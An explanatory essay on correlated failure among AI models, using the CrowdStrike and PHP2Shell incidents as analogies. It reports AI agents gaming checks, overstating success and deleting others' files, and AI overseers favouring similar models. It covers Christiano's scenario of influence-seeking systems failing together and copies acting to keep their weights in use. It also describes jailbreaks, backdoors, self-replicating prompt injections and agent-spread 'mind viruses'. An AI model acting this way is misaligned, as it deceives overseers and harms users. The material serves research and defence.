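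CrowdStrike had an automatic checker for such files, but the checker also assumed 21 values and let the file through. Files of the same type had worked in March and April, which made the company too confident in this one. A test on a few real machines would have revealed the crash almost immediately. A staged rollout would also have revealed it, after crashing only some customers' computers, but CrowdStrike did not use one for this kind of file. Customers who had chosen to stay on an older version of the program were not safe either, because that choice did not apply to these files.

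CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed by then. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the next five days. Parametrix, a cloud outage insurer, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

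CrowdStrike withdrew the file in little more than an hour, which protected computers that had not yet received it. The withdrawal did not repair most of the others, because they crashed each time they started, usually before they could download the corrected version. Someone had to start each of these machines in a special mode, delete the file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, that person first needed a 48-digit recovery key, which some companies kept on servers that had also crashed. CrowdStrike reported about 99% of its Windows installations back online on July 29, ten days after it released the file.

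Computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux machines running Falcon, which never received the file. Having different operating systems helped in the way Geer and colleagues had said it would, although the cause was a security vendor's update and nothing spread from one machine to another.

### PHP's race to patch

In October 2026, websites running PHP were in danger while they waited for a patch. PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. The first arose when a request reached its memory limit at a particular moment, so that PHP left half-finished data behind and later treated it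 as valid. The second could leave PHP using memory that had belonged to an earlier request. On one common type of server, an attacker could trigger the first flaw before any of the website's own code ran. Two sites with nothing else in common could therefore have the same weakness, like the corn varieties of 1970.

A PHP developer had seen the first signs of the memory-allowance flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew of a way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks. Some would have broken existing programs or required changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The security team decided by consensus but couldn't agree, and it feared the consequences of releasing the wrong fix. Work stalled and restarted for months, in what the Foundation later called "a structural failure". The PHP team had good reason to worry about changing every machine at once, which CrowdStrike had been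 too ready to do, but the delay left every machine vulnerable.

On August 11, 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif, which had help from AI, separately reported the same underlying problem, and Calif had a working attack. The PHP Foundation made a fix its top priority. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the largest web hosting companies got the fixes before the public did, so that they could protect a large share of sites before attackers learned the details. The flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online on October 20, two days before the planned release. According to *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), the team released the patches the next day.

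Attackers were trying to exploit the flaw before it was announced. Tsai (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell* that Amazon later found an attempt from October 17 in the records of its decoy servers. It is unclear how the attacker had learned of the flaw. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by the following day. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline as a precaution.

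Yet few of the attempts seem to have worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, as of October 26, one network of decoys had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. A researcher at Perplexity had seen 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, but had set those servers up to make the attack easy. The best evidence of real damage was a report by the security company Dream, cited by Tsai, of a campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some in an environment linked to the US government.

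The early patches at large hosts probably prevented many break-ins, but the flaws were also hard to exploit. According to Steve Bagley of the YouTube channel Computerphile, whose explanation Tsai passes on, the attack needs to hit the same slot in a server's memory repeatedly, and on a busy site other visitors' requests keep changing the order. Servers running identical code were therefore in different states at any moment, which gave them some of the protection that ASLR is designed to provide. This protection may not last, since SC Media UK also reports that the security firm Trail of Bits had privately built an attack that its chief executive said worked on ordinary busy servers with ASLR switched on.

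Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the episode was a real emergency or "mass hysteria". The small number of known victims doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the advance patches and shutdowns. Whittaker thinks the coordination worked and also that "we got lucky".

The patch did not reach everyone. DreamHost, a hosting company, could update its whole network, but thousands of other administrators had to update their own systems. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists no official fix for PHP 8.1 and older versions, so their users had to upgrade, find an unofficial patch or remain exposed. Another serious flaw became public two days after the October release. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP was still preparing the update for it four weeks later.

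### Where the comparison with AI models holds

The corn blight shows how a shared weakness can go unnoticed. The varieties looked different to farmers because they differed in traits farmers cared about, but nearly all of them carried the same gene that made them vulnerable. Products built on one base model can likewise look different to buyers while sharing a weakness.

Models differ most from crops in how they can be corrected. A farmer has to wait for the next planting, and a server administrator has to install a patch. A hosted model, which runs on machines that its developer or a cloud company controls, can change without the user doing anything. Old versions last only as long as the operator runs them, whereas PHP's developers cannot switch off version 8.1. Like PHP's users, people who download an open-weight model can keep running an old version and have to install any update themselves.

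A hosted model also avoids the problem that made the CrowdStrike failure last for days, when each crashed computer had to start properly before it could receive the repair. The software that loads a hosted model's weights is separate from the model, so engineers can restore the old weights however badly the model behaves. This separation is less reliable for the parts of an AI product that run on a customer's computer. For example, a bad release of a coding agent's harness could break the program that fetches the next release.

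ASLR is harder to copy. The operating system can randomise a program's memory addresses because the program's correct behaviour doesn't depend on where its instructions sit. Nobody has identified comparable features of a model's weights, ones that attackers rely on but correct behaviour does not. A jailbreak works through the same understanding of language that makes the model useful. Prompt injection looks even more like the attacks on trust that Birman and Schneider's combination does not prevent. Developers can still vary what surrounds the weights, but they have to accept some change in behaviour or show that there is none.

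A developer also can't count on noticing a bad change as quickly as CrowdStrike did, because not every failure is as obvious as millions of crashed computers. Anthropic's forgetful coding agent kept running and giving plausible answers, and the company took 15 days to fix it.

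## Mistakes that copies of a model make together

Copies of a model can fail together without an attacker, a bad update or a broken server. A model that works as its developer intended still makes mistakes, and everyone who relies on it is exposed to the same ones. A model can leave its users worse off as a group even if it is more accurate than what it replaced.

### A better algorithm with worse results

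In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed how this can happen when two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of applicants. The firms choose in random order. Each can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

In a simplified version, one applicant is outstanding and the rest are equally good. Each of the two recruiters notices the outstanding applicant 80% of the time and ranks her first, but otherwise ranks her last. The algorithm does the same but notices her 90% of the time. All three make their mistakes independently.

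| Rankings used | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 48% | 48% | 96% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, Firm 2 a recruiter | 54% | 44% | 98% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45% | 45% | 90% |

With two recruiters, the outstanding applicant goes unhired only if both overlook her, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). With a shared algorithm, one mistake makes both firms miss her, which happens 10% of the time. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. If the rival uses a recruiter, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of hiring her from 48% to 54%. If the rival uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 44% to 45%. Both firms therefore switch, and each firm's chance falls from 48% to 45%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey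 slower.

The loss can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates, the two firms hired people worth about 4% less in total than if both had used recruiters. In another, with three firms, the difference was about 0.2%. The loss disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In the earlier example with an outstanding applicant, the firms as a group do better by sharing the algorithm once it notices that applicant more than 96% of the time. The result also depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings. For some kinds, sharing makes no difference, and for others a firm does better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate one of its own.

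In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that used the ratings. In one simulation, every firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants got no interview anywhere. When 20 firms used different models, about 20% still got none, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of these rejections were mistakes.

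In another simulation, where each firm hired one person, firms were worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best with the newest model from each of five companies. These models made more similar mistakes than randomly chosen models would, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it. Applicants who found jobs did better when all firms used a single model, because the applicants it rated highly could choose among several offers.

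### Early measurements of shared failure

Researchers first measured shared mistakes in systems that are now outdated. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) compared how often every system failed the same person with the rate expected if the systems failed independently. They trained small models to make predictions from credit and census records, such as whether a person had a job. Sometimes the models were trained on the same people's records, and sometimes on different records from the same collection. The error rates were almost identical, but models trained on the same records usually failed more of the same people.

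The results for shared base models were mixed. On photographs of faces, models built on a common base failed the same people less often, relative to chance, than models trained from scratch. The researchers suspected that the models trained from scratch had all picked up quirks of one small photo collection. In the text test, every model had the same base, and they failed together most when the base stayed frozen and only a small classifier on top learned the new task. So further training can change how much models with a common base fail together.

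In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others that recognised emotions in faces, spoken commands, or whether a review was positive. They compared three competing services for each task, using eleven sets of test data. On one set of speech recordings, the services had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If they had failed independently, all three would have been wrong on 2.7% of the recordings, but all three were wrong on 12.9%.

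Improving one service did little for the people whom all three failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service made a net improvement of 303 reviews on a set of 12,000. None of that net gain came from reviews that both of its rivals misread, because the service corrected 78 of those but newly misread 78 others. About 10% of all the improvements in the study were on inputs that both rivals failed, although such inputs made up 27% of those that the improving service could have corrected.

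### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

When two systems give different wrong answers, a user who consults both can at least see that something is wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore used published answers from two leaderboards to measure how often two language models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had chosen the same wrong option. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on the other, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

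Models from the same company agreed more often, by about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A common base model would explain this, but the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two.

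Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common, simply because both are usually right. Their measure subtracts this expected agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

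The similarity measure is 0 for models that agree only as much as expected from their accuracy, and higher for models that make similar mistakes. It also accounts for each model's confidence in each option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests.

These models are now old, but newer ones have behaved similarly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but was often outvoted. For comparison, a majority of 15 independent models, each right 75% of the time, would be right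 about 98% of the time.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common sense, is weak evidence against the trend towards similarity among better models. Among 12 models, the weaker open-weight ones had the most failures in common, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least like the rest. But the paper measured overlap as the share of questions both models failed out of all those that either failed, and this number is higher for weak models even when they fail independently. Two independent models have an overlap of 33% if each fails half the questions, but 5% if each fails a tenth.

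### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Models can also fail together because a question is hard or flawed. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), a test built from professional finance exams, all 17 models failed the same 188 questions, and on 41 of these they all chose the same wrong option. However, 141 of the 188 questions were missing some of the context needed to answer them, so many of the shared failures may be due to flawed questions rather than monoculture.

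Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that question difficulty accounts for most of the overlap in models' failures. In existing results from 395 models on 27,842 questions, the median pair of models scored 0.498 on the similarity measure of Goel and colleagues, which is a lot of agreement beyond chance. Zinner then used a method from educational testing to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When Zinner adjusted for both, the median correlation between two models' remaining failures was −0.018, or practically zero.

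In a new test of ten models on 1,500 fresh questions, a small positive correlation remained between the failures of different model families. Even a weak correlation can matter in a large group because it adds up over many pairs. But Zinner's result is a good reason not to treat raw agreement as proof of a shared hidden flaw. It also suggests that counting vendors is a poor way to count independent opinions, since the models that failed alike were mostly not grouped by developer.

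Zinner could compare only about 4% of the possible pairs of models, because the rest had not answered enough of the same questions. The study's published data are also not detailed enough for others to repeat the whole analysis.

A more basic problem is that the method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If nearly every model has learned the same false claim from the web, nearly all of them will get a question about it wrong, and the method will rate the question as hard. Adjusting for difficulty will then remove the shared error that a monoculture researcher wants to find, leaving only the similarity between two models beyond what they share with the whole group.

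Toups and colleagues had tried to get around this by having people judge difficulty. The commercial services failed together more often on photographs of faces that people disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that nearly everyone found easy. Human experts share mistakes as well. When two dermatologists and two AI models judged the same 656 photographs of skin, the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than the models' did.

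There is also evidence that some pairs of models share more failures than question difficulty alone would explain. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models, using data compression to estimate how differently they produce text. The pairs that seemed most different had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167). This pattern remained after adjusting for the models' abilities, and hard questions alone would not obviously produce it. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers, which a buyer could notice more easily, predicted almost none of the shared failure.

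Question difficulty probably explains much of the overlap in mistakes between different models, and shared training explains some of the rest. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty may not explain why better models make more similar mistakes. This claim is narrower than Zinner's, and both could be true.

Nearly every copy of a model will fail whether the cause is a weakness peculiar to that model or a question too hard for all models, so the cause matters less to the people affected than to someone looking for a remedy. Using another company's model will help in the first case but not in the second.

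### When one copy checks another

Developers often have one copy of a model review another's work. Like voting, this works better against slips, which a model makes only occasionally, than against misconceptions, which make it wrong nearly every time. A reviewer with the same misconception will tend to approve the error.

Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, of which 50 are slips and 50 are misconceptions. A reviewing copy catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misconceptions, which leaves 5 slips and 45 misconceptions, half the original total. A second reviewing copy with the same catch rates would remove only about 9 of the remaining 50, and a third would remove 4 or 5 more. Nearly all of the errors left would then be misconceptions that three copies had approved.

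These numbers are invented, but experiments with AI judges have found the same mechanism. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Each judge scored weaker models too high, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It scored models more accurate than itself too low, because it could not recognise correct answers to questions it got wrong. Scores were often most inflated for models from the judge's own company.

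Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. The link between similarity and scores weakened but remained after the researchers took accuracy into account. They had no way to make a model less similar without also making it less capable, so they could not show that similarity caused the higher scores. Neither experiment tested identical copies, which are the extreme case of similar models.

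Some researchers worry about a further possibility, that copies acting as overseers might favour one another even when they do recognise a problem.

A copy can catch a misconception if it has information that the original lacked. A reviewer that runs a program will see it crash, even if it believed the code was correct, and looking up a source can correct a false memory. Dividing up the material also helps, up to a point. If three copies each read a different part of a long contract, they may together hold facts that would reveal a problem none of them could see alone. But each copy has to realise that its facts are worth passing on, and if the model tends to overlook a certain kind of clause, all three are likely to leave it out.

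Rejecting a bad piece of work may not stop other copies that have seen it from imitating it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on groups of AI agents, with 20,111 agents in total and six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with an automatic check, and some found ways to pass the check without doing the task, though no outsider was trying to corrupt them. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Other copies may therefore learn the trick if a review leaves the rejected work in a shared record.

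### A bad disposition in every copy

Unlike getting a fact wrong, this kind of cheating can happen even when a model is able to do the work. Researchers call it reward hacking, and it probably comes from training. Developers reward a model when an automatic or human check approves its result. If the model sometimes gets the reward by fooling the check, training strengthens whatever in the weights led it to do so. The developer then copies those weights to every server.

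The same argument applies to any disposition that training produces, including much more dangerous ones. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined an extreme version in which training produces many AI systems that seek influence and behave well because doing so helps them gain it. A war, a natural disaster or some other shock could then change which behavior helps, for many of them at once. As some systems stopped doing their jobs, the disruption would push others into unfamiliar situations, until society could no longer recover from what Christiano called a "correlated automation failure".

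Part of Christiano's argument is stronger for copies of one model, though he was not writing specifically about them. Separately trained systems might have different dispositions, so a shock that made some of them behave badly would leave others working. But if one copy would behave badly in a certain situation, the rest probably would too. A company could run thousands of copies for years without seeing the problem if that situation had never come up. The long record would be evidence only about ordinary conditions, however many copies contributed to it.

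A shared disposition need not lead to a joint failure, for two reasons. The copies may meet the triggering situation at different times, which would scatter the failures and give the developer a chance to notice the early ones. The disposition may also not give the copies a common goal. For example, a disposition to make one's own task look finished could set two copies against each other if one is checking the other's work. Copies would be much more likely to work together if they all aimed for the same outcome in the world, such as keeping their current weights in use. The argument that copies share a disposition is strong, but concluding that they would act as a group requires a further assumption about what that disposition is.

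Tests of reward hacking give some evidence on whether such behaviour is a property of the model version. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

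Faisal gives an example of cheating in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. The test puts each model through the same 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Since the tasks are the same, most of the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% probably comes from the models. The three Google models differ so much that the behaviour seems to depend more on the version than on the company. Someone who switches versions may therefore change how often all of their agents cheat.

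An average over 25 scenarios can hide a failure that all copies of a model share. A model that cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the others would average a cheating rate of 8%, but if a company used a thousand copies for one of those two tasks, all thousand could cheat.

Context also has a large effect on cheating, so a rate from one test does not carry over directly to other work. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks on which they could cheat, for example by looking up the solution. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs with no instruction about cheating and in 8.5% with a strict warning. Four models cheated more after a warning, but each model tried each task only once under each instruction, so these increases may be partly due to chance. In Vaid's experiments, models that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing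 a teammate's cheat.

Rates of misbehavior may be lower in real use than in tests that give models an opportunity to cheat. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions and found that the agent severely overstated its success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent asked to convert a set of tests deleted one it could not convert, then reported that the job was done.

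It is less clear whether a model that cheats on small tasks is also more dangerous on important ones. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to do worse things, such as sabotaging code and pretending to share their developer's aims. This supports treating a high cheating rate as a warning about the whole version. A low rate may be weaker evidence that the version is safe, because a model might cheat only when it has much more to gain than it does in a test.

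A shared context can also make copies behave alike when they otherwise would not. One badly worded line in a system prompt could simultaneously give every copy of a product an incentive to cheat. The company that wrote the line might notice only that its agents had started finishing more tasks.

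## Attacks that work on every copy or spread between copies

Because copies of one model version respond so similarly, a jailbreak or prompt injection that works on one will usually work on the rest. An attacker can find one without access to a victim's copy, using an ordinary account or, if the model has open weights, a download. The attacker can also measure how often the attack works before using it on anyone.

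### What one search is worth

Suppose an attacker has to spend $10,000 to find an input that works against a model, and makes 50 cents from each copy it works on. The attacker loses money if there are 1,000 copies, but takes in $50,000 if there are 100,000. Now suppose those 100,000 copies are split evenly among ten unrelated models, and no attack works on more than one model. Each search still costs $10,000, but the resulting attack works on only 10,000 copies and brings in $5,000, so the attacker loses money on every search.

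Splitting the market this way multiplies the attacker's work by the number of models, which is usually small. Address randomisation makes an attacker guess again on every machine, but developers have no equivalent for a model's weights.

An attack can be useful even if it often fails. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, trying once on each of 10,000 copies will succeed about 2,000 times. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts on one target will succeed at least once about 89% of the time. The randomness in a model's answers therefore gives little protection against anyone who can try again.

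Differences in the other layers of a deployment matter more. An injection written for an email assistant may fail on a coding agent that has the same weights but different instructions and tools, and a safety classifier may block the injection in one product but not in another. Copies serving two users of the same product usually have the same instructions, tools and classifiers.

Developers can benefit in the same way if they search for attacks first. OpenAI has automated the search with GPT-Red, a model trained to attack the company's other models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. OpenAI uses these attacks in training, and reports a sixfold drop in failures for GPT-5.6 Sol on its hardest benchmark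 of direct prompt injections. Training on one discovered attack can then protect every copy of the next version. But attackers can automate their searches too, and they need only one working attack that the developer hasn't dealt with.

### How many attacks break a whole pool

Different models can also fall to the same attack. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how many attacks someone would need to break most of a market. This measure, systemic adversarial robustness, is the smallest number of distinct attacks needed to break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in it. A low value means that a few attacks are enough. Researchers usually measure how often attacks succeed against one model, or how well an attack developed on one model transfers to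 others, but neither figure gives the number of attacks needed.

Suppose a pool has five models, A to E, and an attacker could find three attacks.

| Attack | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | D, E |
| 3 | B, C, D |

Attacks 1 and 2 together break all five models, and no single attack does, so the pool's systemic robustness is 2/5, or 0.4. If the attacker wants to break only 60% of the pool, attack 1 is enough and the value is 0.2. In a different pool of five where each attack broke only one model, breaking all five would take five attacks and the value would be 1. Testing the models one at a time would not show this difference, because an attacker can break every model in either pool.

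Five identical copies of one breakable model, set to give the same answer every time, would score 0.2, the lowest possible for a pool of five. A fleet of 10,000 such copies would score 0.0001.

This is a set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets in a collection that together include every item. Here the items are models, and each attack defines the set of models it breaks. The exact answer can be impractical to compute for a large pool, and nobody has a complete list of possible attacks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy method. They search for one input that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest until they have broken the share of the pool they want.

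The greedy method can use more attacks than necessary. In the example, attack 3 breaks three models, as many as attack 1 does, so the method could start with either. Starting with attack 3 leaves A and E, and no single attack breaks both, so the method uses three attacks instead of two and gives 0.6 when the true value is 0.4. If every search found the best available next attack, the method would use at most about 2.6 times the minimum for a pool of five. Real searches can miss attacks, so this bound isn't guaranteed for them. The measured value is therefore an upper limit, and the pool may be easier to break than the measurement indicates.

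### What distillation did to the pools

The researchers first tried the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Breaking a pool of 20 programs with varied designs and training took more distinct attacks than breaking a pool of 20 that differed only in their random starting points. The researchers then trained the varied programs further on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher model. After that, it took fewer attacks to break 85% of the pool, although attacks on individual programs succeeded about as often as before.

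They then tested language models before and after distillation. One pool had six models, five Qwen and one Llama, and the other had eight models from five developers. The researchers trained both pools on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6, and measured how many attacks it took to get harmful answers from every model. The table gives the average over 100 harmful requests.

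| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude Opus 4.6 outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.258 attacks | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Eight models | 5.408 attacks | 4.072 | 3.824 |

Systemic robustness fell by 47% in total for the six models, from 0.543 to 0.288, and by 29% for the eight, from 0.676 to 0.478. Opus's outputs accounted for most of the fall among the six models and DeepSeek-R1's for most of it among the eight, so neither teacher's outputs were consistently more harmful. Robustness also fell when the researchers used other methods of attack.

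These results fit the idea that students of one teacher come to share its weaknesses, but the experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation. Further training can weaken models' safeguards whoever the teacher is, which makes the models easier to break, together or separately. The experiment did not include a second pool for comparison, with each model trained on a different teacher. If that pool had also become easier to break, the common teacher would not be the main cause.

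They do have some evidence against the simpler explanation. In a pool of ten smaller language models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced systemic robustness by 15.0% and average individual robustness by only 5.3%. But the two percentages are not on the same scale. A request gets the maximum score of 1 if the search never breaks it on enough of the models. If one resistant model then becomes slightly weaker, the request's score can drop sharply even though the models' average robustness has hardly changed.

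The original members of the six-model pool were base models with no safety training. Such a model may fail to give a harmful answer because it doesn't reliably answer requests of any kind. Training it on a capable teacher's outputs could make it better at answering, and the measure would count that improvement as a loss of robustness. This might explain part of the drop from 3.258 to 1.728.

All the models were also fairly small and had open weights, and the main attacks used internal information that customers of a commercial service cannot see. The results show that a pool can become easier to break after its members learn from the same teachers, but not how many attacks would break the large commercial models, which have classifiers and other defences around them.

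### Weaknesses planted upstream

An attacker may be able to plant a weakness in a model instead of searching for one. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker can create a backdoor by slipping poisoned examples into the training data that teach the model to connect the trigger with the behaviour.

If other companies fine-tune the poisoned model, their versions may inherit the backdoor. Their training data will almost never include the trigger, so fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor by accident but does little to train the model to ignore the trigger. Ordinary tests are also unlikely to reveal it. If the trigger appears by chance in one in a billion conversations, ten million test conversations have only about a 1% chance of including it. Whoever planted the backdoor knows the trigger and can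 try it on every product built from the poisoned model.

Distillation can pass a teacher model's traits to a student, even though the student does not start from the teacher's weights and even if a company removes anything suspicious from the teacher's outputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite Cloud and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning* (2025), in which a teacher with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the data. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student had different base models.

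A company that inspects its training data still can't rule out a fault inherited from another model. The risk is greatest when the two models are related. A backdoor with a secret trigger is a much narrower trait than a preference for owls, so it may not pass as easily through data unrelated to it.

### Injections that copy themselves

A prompt injection normally affects only the copies that read it. A self-replicating injection also makes an agent repeat the injection in its output, where another agent may read it. If the second agent runs on the same weights, the injection will probably work again.

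*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) gave an early demonstration of an attack that spreads between AI assistants. The attack, Morris-II, is named after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. It targets AI email assistants that store messages and look up relevant ones when they write a reply. In the researchers' test system, one malicious email could set off a chain in which each assistant leaked confidential information and passed the injection to others. In the paper's first version, the attack also made the assistants send spam, and it worked with injections in images as well as in text.

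Much newer models had the same weakness. In June 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.6 as part of that model's training. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's findings, explains that the company gave its attacking model the extra goal of making the target repeat the injection where others could read it. The attacks succeeded against research models based on GPT-5.4-mini and against GPT-5.5.

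OpenAI disclosed this on September 25, 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes several of the company's examples. One agent answered an email and copied the injection into its reply. Another deleted a folder of reports and then wrote the injection into a file. A third removed a security scan from a program's build instructions. In a longer attack through Slack, a series of messages gradually drew an agent away from its user's task until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

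All of this took place in simulated environments, and OpenAI saw no sign of such an attack anywhere else. Each example involved a single agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents infecting one another. The disclosure shows that capable models will reproduce an injection, which a worm needs in order to spread. It provides much less evidence about how far a worm would get among agents with different tools, owners and instructions.

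OpenAI trains future models to resist self-replicating attacks, among others, but this does not protect copies of older versions still in use.

### Mind viruses and a short warning

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether a mind virus could spread from agent to agent. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. The mind viruses they studied spread by openly persuading other agents, whereas an ordinary prompt injection is disguised as an instruction that the agent should follow. The team included researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

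In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers gave one agent a system prompt that promoted an idea and told the agent to spread it. This agent could only send messages to the others. Each agent kept a memory file, and the researchers counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly advocated the idea at the end of the experiment. They tried harmless ideas, such as love of whales, and harmful ones, such as the supremacy of AI over humans. To find persuasive versions, they had another model rewrite the prompts over many generations and kept the ones that spread best.

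Harmless ideas spread among most of the models. In one run, a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began to focus on software for translating whale sounds. Whether harmful ideas spread depended more on the model. AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Even where the idea spread, the worst behaviour was rare. In one of 20 trials with Gemini, agents sent commands to the cloud service that hosted them, but they more often wrote files meant to preserve the idea.

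The second experiment tested longer chains. An infected agent exchanged messages with a fresh one, and the researchers then wiped both agents' conversations, so the idea could survive only in files. Newly infected agents then met other fresh agents, for up to ten rounds. Some ideas lasted for many rounds with their message mostly intact. Others changed as they spread. One that began as an argument for American dominance turned into remarks about the type of computer the agents were running on.

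These viruses often stopped working when the model or its setup changed. This protects a mixed population more than a uniform one, because if every agent runs the same model with the same default files, someone who has bred a virus for that combination doesn't need it to work on any other.

A brief warning about mind viruses in the system prompt gave agents near-total immunity, which is the most useful finding for a defender. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese feature article on AI worms, describes one test of this defence in more detail. The researchers spent 15 generations trying to breed a virus that could get past the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of the more than 150 candidates spread.

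Adding a warning takes unusually little effort, but Haiku already resisted the harmful ideas without one, so it was fairly easy to protect. A stronger test would put as much effort into breeding viruses against a more susceptible model that had been given the warning. A careless operator could also leave the warning out of a product's system prompt.

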